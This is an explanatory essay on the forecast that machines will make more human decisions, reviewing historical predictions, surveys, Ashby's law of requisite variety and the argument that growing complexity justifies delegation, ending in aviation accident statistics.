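# Will Machines Make Our Decisions? The Forecast of Nonhuman Decision-Makers and the Argument from Complexity

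## What was forecast, and what counts as a decision by a machine?

Automated decision-making is the use of machines to settle questions that people would otherwise settle by judgement, such as whether a bank lends to an applicant or which patient a hospital treats first. Writers have predicted its spread since the first electronic computers of the 1940s. In October 2007, the World Future Society, an American association for people who study the future, published a short version of the prediction as the last of the ten forecasts in its annual list. The society's editors predicted that "nonhuman entities" would make more decisions for people because, they said, technology was making life more complex and human competence was not keeping up.

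The editors drew the list, "Outlook 2008", from the past year's issues of the society's magazine, *The Futurist*. Forno (2007) copied it to a mailing list on 9 October under the title *Top 10 Forecasts from 'The Futurist' Magazine*. The decision-makers in the three-sentence tenth item are "electronically enabled teams in networks", robots with artificial intelligence, and "other noncarbon life-forms". The decisions are financial, health, educational "and even political". The editors' reason was that workers' competence "is not keeping pace well enough to avoid disasters due to human error". They credited the idea to Arnold Brown's article "'Not with a Bang': Civilization's Accelerating Challenge", from the September–October issue. The argument in this form comes from the editors' summary rather than Brown's full article.

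The word "nonhuman" is applied to robots and also to teams that work through a network, although such teams consist of people and are not noncarbon life-forms. The word fits all these cases if it means any decision-maker other than an individual person, whether a program, a robot or a networked group. On this reading, a firm that replaces one manager's judgement with that of an online committee helps the forecast come true just as much as a firm that installs a program.

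The item also lacks a date and a quantity, though others on the same list had both, such as a billion millionaires by 2025 or a seventy-fold rise by 2080 in the number of Africans in danger from floods. The editors did not estimate how many decisions machines were making in 2007 or say over what period the number would grow. They also did not explain whether they meant the number of decisions or their importance. A spam filter makes more choices in a day than a court makes in a year, so a forecast about number alone was almost certain to come true. The forecast is a risky claim only if it concerns consequential decisions, meaning those that change someone's money, health, liberty, rights or prospects. The fields the editors chose suggest that they had these in mind.

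The 2007 announcement presents the ten items as the magazine's "most thought-provoking" ideas rather than its most probable ones. Three years later, in text that *Forecasts From The Futurist Magazine* (2010) reproduces, the editors added that they meant such forecasts as "conversation starters".

### One loan, three degrees of delegation

To "make a decision for us" can mean several things, and an application for a loan shows the differences.

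In the mildest arrangement, the bank's program uses the applicant's income, debts and payment history to produce a score. A loan officer considers the score along with the rest of the file, and no loan is made without the officer's approval. This is decision support, in which a person makes the decision with advice from a machine.

Suppose instead that the program approves or refuses each loan, and the officer sees the result and has a day to reverse it. This is a machine decision with a human veto, because the result stands unless somebody acts. When the officer goes on holiday, the program keeps deciding on loans, and the only change is that nobody catches its mistakes.

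The bank may also drop the officer altogether. The program refuses the loan, and a letter goes out without any employee having read the file. This is a machine decision without review. The applicant may be able to complain, but only after the refusal has taken effect, and the applicant has to start the process.

Decision support differs from the other two arrangements in what happens if no person acts. A decision is delegated when a machine settles its outcome unless a person steps in, as with both the loan with a veto and the loan without review. The 2007 forecast makes most sense as a forecast about delegated decisions, because if advice counted, ordinary office spreadsheets would already have fulfilled it.

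An organisation chart does not always show which arrangement is in force. An officer who has two minutes for each file and sees little in it except the score will seldom depart from the score. In Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), a collection of expert predictions, Micah Altman, an information scientist at MIT, expected people to stay "in the loop" for the most prominent decisions, or even to hold final authority, but to get nearly all their information from automated analyses and summary scores. They could then do little except "flag the most obvious anomalies" or add noise. Adam Nagy of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who was more hopeful about the future in his own answer to Pew, conceded that a human reviewer "might simply serve as a rubber stamp". Counting how often the officer prevails when officer and program disagree is a better test than reading the job description.

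Some object that machines never really decide anything, because somebody at the bank chose the data and set the cut-off score. Jeremy Foote, a computational social scientist, made a similar argument to Pew Research Center, saying that algorithms carry out their designers' goals and that people select the parameters and prune the results. People do make these choices, but setting a rule for a hundred thousand applicants is different from deciding about one of them, and the employee who set the cut-off does not know that this particular applicant exists. It seems fair to keep saying, as people ordinarily do, that the program refuses the loan, while remembering that a person set the rule.

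### The governing machine of 1948

The idea that machines might make decisions because people cannot cope is much older than *The Futurist*'s list. On 28 December 1948 the French daily *Le Monde* published "Towards the governing machine", an article by the Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle. Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique* describes him as a philosopher with training in mathematical logic. He had been reading *Cybernetics*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener's book on control and communication in animals and machines, published that October.

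The full text, which the activist group Pièces et main d'œuvre republished in *Règne machinal* (2021), begins with modest machines. Some already existed, such as the anti-aircraft predictors that estimated where a pilot under fire would fly next. Dubarle also thought it feasible to build machines that could run a postal cheque office, manage a bank's accounts, or play chess better than the average human. All these machines gather data and work towards a result, and Dubarle noticed that the result could be a decision as easily as a piece of knowledge.

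Dubarle then turned to the economy and the state. A machine might collect information on production and markets, then use people's average psychology and the measures available to the government to work out the most likely course of events. A larger apparatus might cover the whole system of political decisions. Dubarle could imagine a time when it would make up, for good or ill, for the obvious inadequacy of political leaders and their usual institutions. This is an early outline of the reason given in 2007, but applied to politicians instead of workers.

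Dubarle took the mathematics from John von Neumann's theory of games, which deals with situations where each player's best move depends on what the others do. He thought government resembles a game with many players and incomplete rules. A state with enough data and computing power would be the shrewdest player in every game and the only one to coordinate all the separate moves. Everyone else would then have to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan, and the state would need no violence to bring this about.

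Dubarle doubted that a governing machine was close, and he saw two obstacles. The first was the volume of information, a problem that faster machines could be expected to reduce. The second was instability. The rules of chess stay fixed during a game, whereas the rules of human affairs change as people react to what has happened so far, sometimes very quickly. His example was the Gallup poll's failure to predict Harry Truman's victory in the American presidential election a few weeks earlier. He thought prediction might hold steady if the mass of players were either unaware enough for informed players to exploit them or willing to leave the game to one leader or a few. More computing power does not remove this second obstacle, because people can learn what the machine predicts about them and act differently.

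Triclot (2010) notes in *La machine à gouverner* that when Dubarle wrote his article, there were hardly any real computers anywhere, and none in France. Dubarle also missed the idea of a universal machine, a single computer that can run any program, and pictured something closer to a large office's punched-card equipment on an enormous scale. By September 1950 he saw less urgency, writing in the review *Esprit* that the means for scientifically effective government had barely begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

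Wiener replied in the same year, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book for general readers. He feared that a small group could use such machines to tighten its hold on everyone else, or that rulers could adopt political methods as narrow as if a machine had devised them. He did not expect the machines to take control of humanity by themselves. *La pluralité des rapports à la technique et la science politique plurielle*, an essay in political science, presents this exchange as a heated debate set off by a virulent article. That seems exaggerated, since Dubarle had called Wiener's book extraordinary and the two men feared much the same thing.

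*Le Monde* returned to the phrase in October 1980, in an article by Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of France's school for senior civil servants. Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted it beside Dubarle's. Computers were in ordinary use by then, and Kalfon counted 120,000 automated files in France and estimated that the average French person appeared in two hundred of them. He argued that computers answer questions people have framed, so they make their owners more efficient but not wiser. He also argued that an official who hides behind the machine has given up a freedom. His fear that the state would use calculation as an excuse differed from Dubarle's, which was that it would calculate too well.

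### RAND asks for dates

Neither Dubarle nor the editors of *The Futurist* gave a date that anyone could check. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the military, asked for dates in a survey that ran from 1963 to 1964. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 experts and received replies from 82, of whom 42 were RAND staff or consultants. They sorted the respondents into six panels, one on automation and the others on subjects such as space travel and the prevention of war.

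Their procedure, the Delphi technique, replaces a committee meeting with a series of questionnaires. Because the experts do not debate face to face, a persuasive speaker or a reluctance to back down in public has less influence on the result. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart. In the first round, the experts suggested developments they thought possible. In the second, they estimated the probability that each development on the list would occur in each of a series of future periods. From these estimates, Gordon and Helmer calculated the year by which each expert thought the development had a 50% chance of having occurred. They then reported the panel's median year and its quartiles, the two years that enclose the middle half of the answers. In the later rounds, the experts learned the majority view, and those who disagreed gave reasons, which went back to the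 whole panel.

A median of 1979 therefore means that half the panel put the even-odds year at 1979 or earlier, not that they expected the event in 1979.

The method tends to bring opinions together, but a panel can agree and still be wrong. On the use of drugs to alter personality, the science panel's median began at 2050, moved to 2000 in the next round and finished at 1983. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question in the meantime, and the panels' membership had changed. Events over those few months were not enough to explain so large a shift. The panels were also small, averaging 14.5 completed questionnaires per round, so a few people could move a median a long way.

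Three of the automation panel's items concern machine decisions. For widespread automatic decision-making by management, in "industrial and national planning", the median was 1979 and the quartiles were 1977 and 1997. The range is lopsided, with a quarter of the panel putting even odds in 1997 or later. The panel also considered the automated interpretation of medical symptoms and automated voting, by which it meant "legislating through automated plebiscite". Gordon and Helmer listed the developments in order of their median dates. The medical item comes after the management item and before several expected by 2000. The plebiscite comes later still, but before an item with a median of 2010.

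The three predictions have turned out differently. Companies let programs approve credit, flag fraud and set workers' shifts, but ministers and officials still draw up national plans, so the panel was at best half right about management and probably early. Machines interpret medical images and symptoms, though as late as 2022 a technology entrepreneur wrote to Pew Research Center that robots were only "beginning to outperform radiologists". No country makes its laws by automated plebiscite. In a plebiscite the citizens decide and the machine only collects and counts their votes, so this prediction belongs with the "teams in networks" of 2007 more than with the robots.

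RAND's survey has a mixed record. Bauman (2020) reviewed it for RAND in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* and found hits, such as automated translation, artificial organs and oral contraceptives, and clear misses, such as the control of gravity. The panels expected the world population to reach 8 billion around 2100, but it was already 7.8 billion when Bauman wrote. These are selected examples and don't give an overall success rate. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, evaluated one hundred technical forecasts for the year 2000 made in the same era by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener (not Norbert Wiener), and found that about 45% came true. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind them. By that measure, confident experts of the 1960s were wrong about technology roughly half the time, so a panel's agreement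 is no reason to place special trust in a forecast of machine decision-making from that period.

Gordon and Helmer listed the ideas that had surprised them, including the use of computers as "colleagues" rather than servants.

### Who will be in control in 2035?

By the 2020s, few experts doubted that machines would take part in decisions, and the question had become whether people would stay in control. Between 29 June and 8 August 2022, Pew Research Center and Elon University asked experts whether, by 2035, smart machines, bots and AI systems would "be designed to allow humans to easily be in control" of most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. In the results, published in February 2023, 56% of the 540 respondents said no and 44% said yes.

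That is a margin of about 65 people, and Pew Research Center warns that the results represent only the respondents, so they can't be taken as the view of experts in general. The organisers emailed more than 10,000 experts and members of "the interested public", encouraged them to share the link, and relied on whoever chose to respond. Nearly three-quarters of those who gave a location were in North America. The respondents also answered before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, when few members of the public had talked with a capable AI system.

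The question's wording is also unclear. In a blog post that shares the survey's title, *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), one respondent observed that the question might be about whether any controllable technology will exist or about whether most technology will be controllable. This respondent was sure that controllable technology would exist but unsure that people would use it. The same post gives credit as an example of a decision that is already out of the individual's hands, because the credit agency makes it. "Human control" could therefore mean control by any human or control by the person affected. If a loan officer can veto the decision, a human controls the loan, but the applicant has no more control than before. The survey's two answers were also not quite symmetrical. Pew Research Center describes the 44% as people who "hope or expect" that control will be easy, so the figure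 may include some who hope for this without forecasting it.

The written explanations are more useful than the percentages, and some directly address the reason given in 2007. J. Nathan Matias, who leads the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, told Pew Research Center that the world "will become no less complex" by 2035, so society will keep delegating important decisions to bureaucracy, digital records and automated rules. His main concern is which humans run these systems, and whether they understand the consequences and answer for failures. Grace Chomba, of the Kenyan organisation DotConnectAfrica, also began from an "increasingly complex world", but she predicted that AI will help people find their way in it and keep them from being overwhelmed. Two people can therefore accept the premise about complexity and still disagree about whether machines will take decisions away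 from people or help people make them.

Forecasters also disagreed about whether the market would favour systems that decide well. Robert D. Atkinson, who founded the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, expected autonomous systems to make more accurate and timely decisions than people on average, "or else they wouldn't be used", and expected people to be able to override most of them. Christopher W. Savage, a lawyer in Washington, argued that the organisations supplying such systems will often want to steer people's choices rather than improve them. Atkinson's argument holds best where the person affected by the decision also chooses the system, as a driver chooses a navigation app. But a loan applicant does not choose the bank's lending program, and the bank may accept a cheap program that misjudges some applicants.

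Respondents also differed over how far delegation would go, and the three degrees help to sort their answers. Jon Lebkowsky, a digital strategist, expected decision support to remain the rule wherever life and health are at stake. Henning Schulzrinne, a computer scientist and internet pioneer, told Pew Research Center that by 2035 automated decision-making would affect "all high-volume transactions", including hiring, credit, renting, access to health care and dealings with the criminal justice system. He added that wealth and status would determine who could contest the result. Sam Lehman-Wilzig, of Bar-Ilan University in Israel, went furthest. He thought people would keep personal AI advisers fitted to their own values but would happily let machines run public policy autonomously, once they were satisfied that the machines were no more biased than human policymakers. His forecast is close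 to Dubarle's governing machine, except that people would consent to the machine's rule instead of having to choose between ruin and the plan.

In April 2025, Elon University's researchers again looked ahead to 2035. In Anderson and Rainie (2025), *Expert Views on the Impact of AI*, many experts worried about AI's effect on people's ability to act independently and to think about complex matters, while some hoped it would improve people's decision-making. The Center Square's *Elon poll* reports a companion poll of 1,005 American adults, in which more than half expected AI's effects on twelve human capacities, including the sense of individual agency, to be more negative than positive over the next ten years. Both studies concern AI's effects on people's abilities rather than who controls a given decision, so neither can show whether the split of 56 to 44 has changed since 2022.

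## Does growing complexity give a good reason to hand decisions to machines?

The 2007 item gives its reason in a few words. Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Technology makes the systems people depend on more complex.
2. People's competence to run those systems rises more slowly.
3. The resulting competence gap, the distance between what the systems demand and what people can reliably do, leads to disasters through human error.
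4. Machines would make fewer errors than people on the same decisions.
5. Therefore people will hand more of these decisions to machines.

The argument depends on a comparison with machines, which the editors left out. Even if people run a power station badly, there may be no machine that can run it better. Accident records can help show whether the gap causes disasters, and studies of accuracy can help show whether machines make fewer mistakes. Even if both supported the argument, people might delegate for reasons other than complexity, and delegating might still be unwise.

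The conclusion is a prediction, though it is easy to mistake for advice. A bank that replaces its loan officers with a cheap program helps the forecast come true even if the program misjudges more applicants than the officers did. But anyone who recommends the change has to show that the program's mistakes do less harm in total than the officers' did, that no cheaper way of helping the officers would work as well, and that a wrongly refused applicant can still find somebody to correct the mistake.

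### Twelve faults and three buttons

The best-known formal support for the idea of a competence gap is a theorem about control. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) described control as a game in which a disturbance arrives, a regulator responds, and the two together determine the outcome. The regulator may be a thermostat, a pilot or a government, and it succeeds if the outcome stays within acceptable limits. Ashby asked how far a regulator with a limited set of responses can succeed.

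Suppose a control room operator has three buttons for dealing with twelve possible faults, and no button gives the same result for two different faults. Each button can then produce a particular outcome, such as a safe shutdown, for at most one fault. The three buttons together can produce that outcome for at most three faults, so the twelve faults lead to at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 different outcomes, however clever the operator is. If a safe shutdown is the only acceptable outcome, the operator can achieve it for no more than three of the twelve faults. Achieving it every time would take twelve buttons.

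Ashby called this the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of distinct possibilities. When variety is measured in logarithms, the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses. In the control room, that minimum is about 3.6 bits minus 1.6 bits, which leaves 2 bits, or four outcomes. If technology multiplies the possible faults while the operator's range of responses stays the same, the operator loses some control. Ashby concluded that an economist or an ecologist with a fixed capacity must neglect some problems, but can choose which. He also applied the law to dictators, and reckoned that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power".

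The law also applies to machines. Ashby stressed that it concerns the possible arrangements of a table, regardless of what the regulator is made of, so no new device or circuit could overturn it. A computer with three buttons, like the operator, leaves at least four outcomes. It does better than the operator only if it has more responses or can tell more faults apart.

The result also holds only if no button gives the same outcome for two different faults, a condition that real systems often fail to meet. If each button gave each of its outcomes for two faults, the minimum would fall from four outcomes to two. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler does not know which of three guests is coming to dinner, but he needs only two drinks because sherry suits two of the guests and gin suits the third. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, by Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn,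 rejects the popular version of the law, in which a controller always needs as much variety as its surroundings. Their counterexample is a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet usually finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment.

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, went further and called the law of requisite variety "a limited tautology" that can lead designers to overlook good options. Ashby had written that the law owes nothing to experiment. The law shows that a competence gap is possible and that cleverness alone cannot close it. It cannot show that nurses or traders have such a gap, because someone would first have to find out how many different disturbances they face and how many of these the same response would handle. Ashby also denied that size by itself makes a system hard to control. A plant with a thousand parts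 may be easy to run if the parts fail in only a few patterns.

### Why 99% is not enough

A second calculation shows how rare mistakes can make a long task likely to fail. If a person gets each step right with probability 0.99, and a single mistake ruins the result, the chance of completing ten steps is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 0.90. For a hundred steps it is about 0.37, so the person will fail nearly two times in three.

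| Chance of getting each step right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* applies the same calculation to systems with many parts, showing how a system that needs all its components can be much less reliable than any one of them. In his example, a traditional farm depended on a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and could often borrow from a neighbour when something went wrong. A modern farm may also depend on satellite positioning, specialised chips and remote servers that determine when to water the corn, and one failure can affect many such farms at once.

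The same arithmetic applies to machines. A machine that makes a tenth as many errors per step as a person can handle a chain about ten times as long before it becomes equally unreliable. The table also assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. If a colleague catches nine in ten of a person's mistakes before they do harm, that person moves from the first row of the table to the second without any machine, so the arithmetic is as good a reason to check work as to delegate it. Manheim notes that modern computer networks stay reliable although their parts often fail, because engineers planned for the failures with backups and other precautions, which work against the faults they expected.

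### From "the major problem of the age" to "complexipacity"

Versions of the complexity argument circulated long before 2007. In 1970 the British cyberneticist Stafford Beer wrote a paper for a science panel of the US House of Representatives, later reprinted in *Computers and People* (1974). "Handling complexity seems to be the major problem of the age", he wrote, as handling materials had been for earlier generations. He argued that society had outgrown its institutions' ability to regulate it. Information had once been scarce, he said, but now there was far more than anyone could absorb, and firms and governments kept paying for more.

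Beer's remedy was to redesign institutions so that computers would filter information and carry it to where people could use it, like a nervous system for society. He also thought that complexity grew largely because the capacity to handle data grew. If so, better computers help people manage complexity but also add to it, which raises the level of competence they need.

Thomas Homer-Dixon, a Canadian political scientist, called this an "ingenuity gap". A summary of his talk from the Carnegie Endowment (2000), a think tank in Washington, defines the term as a society's need for ingenuity to maintain a certain standard of living rising faster than its supply. In an interview with the webzine Uncommon Good, he attributed the rising need to population growth, higher consumption per person and more powerful technologies, which together produce denser networks that carry more material, energy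 and information faster. His book, Homer-Dixon (2000), *The Ingenuity Gap*, says that "some face" such a gap, so he did not claim that every society does. In the article that first set out the idea, he explained how a gap can reinforce itself, because in some societies a shortage of resources increases the need for ideas while making them harder to produce.

Homer-Dixon distinguished technical ingenuity, which produces inventions, from social ingenuity, which produces institutions such as markets and banks. He thought technical ingenuity often requires social ingenuity first, because companies do little research unless working markets and property rights let them profit from it. On his account, a society short of ingenuity may need better courts or banking laws before it needs better machines.

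David Pearce Snyder, a contributing editor of *The Futurist*, gave the version closest to the 2007 forecast in *Complexipacity* (Pearce Snyder, 2010). His brother Tom, a designer, had coined the title word to mean a person's capacity to deal with complexity. Tom had spent weeks trying to build an interactive website and had started over with a third piece of software when he announced that he had exceeded his complexipacity. Snyder began asking audiences of managers whether they had exceeded theirs, and people around the room raised their hands.

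A show of hands is weak evidence, especially when the speaker has just given the audience the word for their complaint. Snyder admitted that there is no standard measure of complexity and that the evidence for its growth is largely anecdotal. Without a measure, nobody can say that complexity is growing faster than competence. Some people who answered his call for papers argued that life had always been this complex and that new technology feels difficult only until it becomes routine. Snyder found this plausible but replied, drawing on the physicist Freeman Dyson, that human choices now determine the survival of every species, so people carry more responsibility even if the world "may, in fact, be no more complex than it was before". His argument then rests on growing responsibility instead of growing complexity.

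The end of his brother's story is also awkward for the argument. Tom had blamed his own mental limits for a problem with his equipment. He was using a slightly outdated version of the web software on a computer whose operating system needed an upgrade, and once he had dealt with both, he finished the site.

Snyder cited an experiment by the psychologist Graeme Halford as evidence for that limit. In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford and colleagues (2005) asked people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others. For example, the effect of a drug's dose may depend on the patient's age, and this dependence may differ between men and women. According to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), the participants were 30 academics, who used bar graphs to complete partial descriptions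 of the interactions. Their accuracy and speed fell significantly when the number of interacting variables rose from three to four. With five, they did no better than chance.

Halford and colleagues concluded that people can consider at most about four variables together. *The Magical Mystery Four*, a review of research on working memory, gives a similar limit of three to five meaningful items in a young adult's central memory store. But Halford's team deliberately chose problems that are hard to break into parts, so that participants had to consider all the variables together. Outside the laboratory, people usually can break a problem up, write down intermediate results, or learn to treat several facts as one item. An accountant handles thousands of figures this way. The experiment therefore supports delegation, or at least help from a machine, for decisions in which five or more factors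 interact and nobody can separate them. It does not show how common such decisions are.

In 2020 Roger Spitz, a foresight consultant, argued that machines could take over strategic decisions without becoming exceptional, because they would only have to be better than people. He thought neither people nor AI systems did well in complex situations, where causes become clear only afterwards. Comparing machines with people is the right standard for judging a replacement, but it also means that people's poor performance is no argument for a machine that performs worse. Spitz himself hoped that leaders would improve enough to stay involved.

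### Drifting into dependence

The most notorious version of the argument appears in *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995) by Theodore Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, who killed three people and injured many others with bombs over 17 years. *The Washington Post* published the text, signed "FC", that September after he threatened to send another bomb unless a newspaper printed it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reprinted a passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and named its author only on the following page. Joy (2000) then brought the passage to a wide audience in *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in the magazine *Wired*.

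Kaczynski began by supposing that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people. As society's problems became more complex, he expected people to let machines make more of the decisions because the machines' decisions brought better results. He did not expect people to surrender power deliberately or machines to seize it. Eventually the decisions needed to keep the system running would be too complex for any human to make intelligently, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". If people did keep control, he thought, a tiny elite would hold it and would no longer need everyone else.

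Bill Joy, a computer scientist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage. When Joy raised his worries about such futures with the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. This is little comfort, because Kaczynski had described exactly that process.

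Kaczynski and the editors of *The Futurist* made nearly the same prediction, but he offered it as a warning. A person can accept that people will delegate decisions and conclude that they should stop early, while they can still manage without the machines. The passage's weak point is its starting assumption that machines are already better at everything, so Kaczynski never had to consider machines that are better at some decisions and worse at others. In that case, people have a reason to keep some decisions, and with them some of the ability to run things.

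### Other ways to close the gap

If the competence gap is real, handing over the decision is one way to close it, but Ashby listed several others. A regulator can lower its standards, which he considered a somewhat trivial solution, or add to its own capacity. It can also look for a constraint, a pattern which shows that the disturbances are less varied than they seemed. Lowering standards matters more than Ashby allowed, because Homer-Dixon defined the ingenuity gap relative to a certain standard of living. For example, a railway that runs fewer trains at longer intervals lowers its standard of service and makes its controllers' job easier.

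Organisations can also simplify. Snyder describes a procedure at IBM for finding "needless complexity", such as outdated rules and unnecessary layers of review. Staff sort it into four types and follow five steps to reduce it. Snyder notes the irony of using a complex process to remove complexity, and IBM's authors warn of political resistance because some people will defend the complications.

Slowing down helps because a controller can do only so much per second. In another of Ashby's exercises, the officers on a ship's bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second, which comes to about six bits of information a second. If the captain halves the ship's speed, rocks and shoals come up half as often, and the officers have twice as long to deal with each. Beer thought society had the opposite problem, because news reached institutions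 and citizens almost at once while the full picture formed slowly. They therefore reacted by reflex, and he compared the result to a muscle in spasm.

Opinion is divided on whether training can increase people's ability to handle complexity. Thomas Owen Jacobs, a behavioural scientist whose work Snyder summarises, found that this ability seems to stop growing naturally between the ages of 26 and 29, though demanding experience can still increase it later. Sheila Rossan, another contributor to the collection Snyder edited, believed that each person's potential is set early, perhaps at birth, and that good schools and managers can only help people use it. Training has limits on either view, but any particular machine would have limits too.

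Dividing the labour has a longer record than any of these. Richard Maynard, a management consultant who had to choose between several treatments for cancer, recruited a few colleagues to search for information and discuss it with him. Their help gave him more capacity to work through the choice, but he made the decision himself. The "nonhuman entities" in the 2007 forecast include such a group if it works through a network, so one of the main alternatives to a machine would also help the forecast come true.

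After the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in April 2010, the columnist David Brooks argued in *The New York Times* that modern technology had become too complex for people to manage adequately. He wanted to help them guard against groupthink, false security and the gradual acceptance of greater risks. Steven Novella (2010), in *Our Coming Robot Overlords*, agreed that these measures work and added the checklist, which the surgeon Atul Gawande had recommended. But Novella suspected that they were only "stop-gap measures", because complexity would keep rising and better habits have limits. People were already using computers to automate checklists and connect specialists.

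After making the case for machines, Novella questioned its first premise, suggesting that complexity may rise and fall instead of always increasing. Desktop publishing, for example, replaced the elaborate system once needed to publish a magazine with something relatively simple. People also seem to adjust the complexity of their own lives, adding activities when technology makes things easier and cutting back when they reach the limit of their tolerance. The magazine example is weaker than it seems, because the computer that simplified the publisher's work contained far more parts than the old equipment. Still, publishers have to cope only with the part they use, which is also the part that matters for the competence gap.

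### How much does anyone need to understand?

The complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman accepted that technology has outgrown human understanding but did not conclude that people must hand over control. In RealClearBooks' *Technology is Too Complicated*, an interview about his 2016 book *Overcomplicated*, he said that each expert knows only part of a system and nobody understands the whole or all its errors. He called this condition the "Entanglement", a name he borrowed from Hillis. In *Tech's Not Our God or Our Devil* (2016), an extract from the book, he advised readers to become comfortable with systems they will never completely understand, and was hopeful that humanity could handle what it had built.

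Arbesman would study machines the way biologists study living things. No biologist understands every process in a living cell, but biologists learn a great deal by studying one part at a time. According to Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, he would have "field biologists" of technology catalogue a system's details, failures and bugs. They would also disturb the system on purpose, as laboratory biologists cause mutations in bacteria, to learn how much it can tolerate before it breaks.

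The philosopher Alva Noë (2016) summed up Arbesman's prescription as intellectual modesty and a better appreciation of where the new complexity comes from, and asked whether that is enough. In a much older theorem relevant to his question, Conant and Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well must contain a model of it, and that a living brain must therefore model its surroundings. By this argument, people who understand nothing about a system cannot regulate it well. But a model can leave out a great deal. A driver needs to know how the car brakes on a wet road, but not the chemistry of the brake fluid. Partial understanding is enough when it covers the disturbances that matter, and it fails when an unfamiliar one comes from a part of the system that nobody had studied. A machine that learned from past cases also has a partial model, and its gaps may be harder to find.

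### Speed, cost and blame

People may also delegate decisions for reasons that have little to do with complexity, such as speed. The anti-aircraft predictors that impressed Dubarle in 1948 solved a problem that a mathematician could have solved on paper, but the aircraft would have been gone by then. Manheim cites the defence scholar Richard Danzig, who argued that automation increasingly takes people out of decisions and that competition makes this unavoidable. If one firm's program responds in a thousandth of a second, a rival that waits for an employee loses the business, even when the employee would have decided better.

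Another reason to hand decisions to machines is to save labor. Ashby imagined a heated water bath that three things can disturb: a cold draught, sunshine or a cold object dropped into it. A device with three fixed responses can deal with any sequence of these disturbances, even though there are 3^400 possible sequences of 400. A person could do the same but would have to stand beside the bath all year, so the owner installs a thermostat because the work is repetitive, not because it is too complex for a person.

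Blame avoidance is harder to document, since few people admit to it. In 1980, Lucien Kalfon complained about officials who hide behind the computer. An official who must refuse a benefit can tell the applicant that the system produced the refusal, and a manager can say the same about a dismissal. If this motive is strong, organisations will be especially keen to delegate unpopular decisions, including simple ones.

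These explanations lead to different expectations about which decisions people would delegate first. If complexity were the main cause, they would start with the decisions they find hardest to understand, whereas speed and cost would lead them to start with frequent, routine ones. The early pattern fits speed and cost better. Beer wrote in 1970 that "we can now automate whatever we can exactly specify", and the decisions people can specify exactly are mostly those they understand well. Half a century later, Spitz found that machines were still typically used for optimisation and repetitive tasks, while executives and boards decided on mergers and large investments.

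That order is not conclusive, because it also reflects what machines could do at the time. A firm could not have handed a merger decision to a machine in 1970, even if complexity had been its only concern. The explanations are easier to tell apart once machines can handle both routine and difficult decisions, because a firm can then choose which to hand over. Complexity and speed are also partly the same cause if, as Homer-Dixon argued, denser networks carry information faster.

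This difference in motive matters for the premise that machines err less. Someone who delegates to avoid disasters has a reason to compare the machine's errors with those of the staff, and to take the decision back if the machine does worse. But an employer who wants to save on wages or avoid blame can leave the machine in place as long as other people suffer the consequences of its mistakes. So the forecast could come true even where machines make more errors than the people they replace.

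## Is human error growing as technology becomes more complex?

The 2007 forecast assumes that people's competence is falling behind and that disasters follow. Counting disasters cannot test this by itself, because the count also depends on how much people do:

Expected disasters = number of tasks × chance of an error in each task × chance that an error leads to disaster.

Suppose a ferry company runs 10,000 crossings a year. Its crews make a serious mistake on one crossing in a hundred, and one in fifty of those mistakes ends in an accident, so the company can expect two accidents a year. If it doubles the number of crossings, it can expect four, although the crews are no worse at their jobs. If it then installs an alarm that catches half the mistakes in time, the expected number falls back to two, although the crews make as many mistakes as before. The number of accidents can therefore rise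 or fall without any change in people's competence.

### A billion departures

Commercial aviation has the best records for testing the premise. Airliners now contain far more software and electronics than the first jets did, and they share the sky with many more aircraft. According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), large commercial jets made 998 million departures between 1959 and 2025 and had 645 fatal accidents. From the decade ending in 2015 to the decade ending in 2025, departures rose by 22%, but the rate of fatal accidents fell by 60% and Boeing's count of fatal accidents roughly halved.

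The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), also counts propeller-driven airliners and reports one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025. The rate for 2012 to 2016 was one for every 3.5 million, according to AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*.

Death counts for a single year can vary widely by source. For 2025, Boeing lists 67 deaths on board and IATA lists 394. Much of the difference comes from the crash of Air India Flight 171 in June 2025, which killed 241 people on board. Boeing left it out because an international study group had not yet decided what type of accident it was. Including it would barely change the trend, since it would raise Boeing's count of fatal accidents for the decade from 31 to 32.

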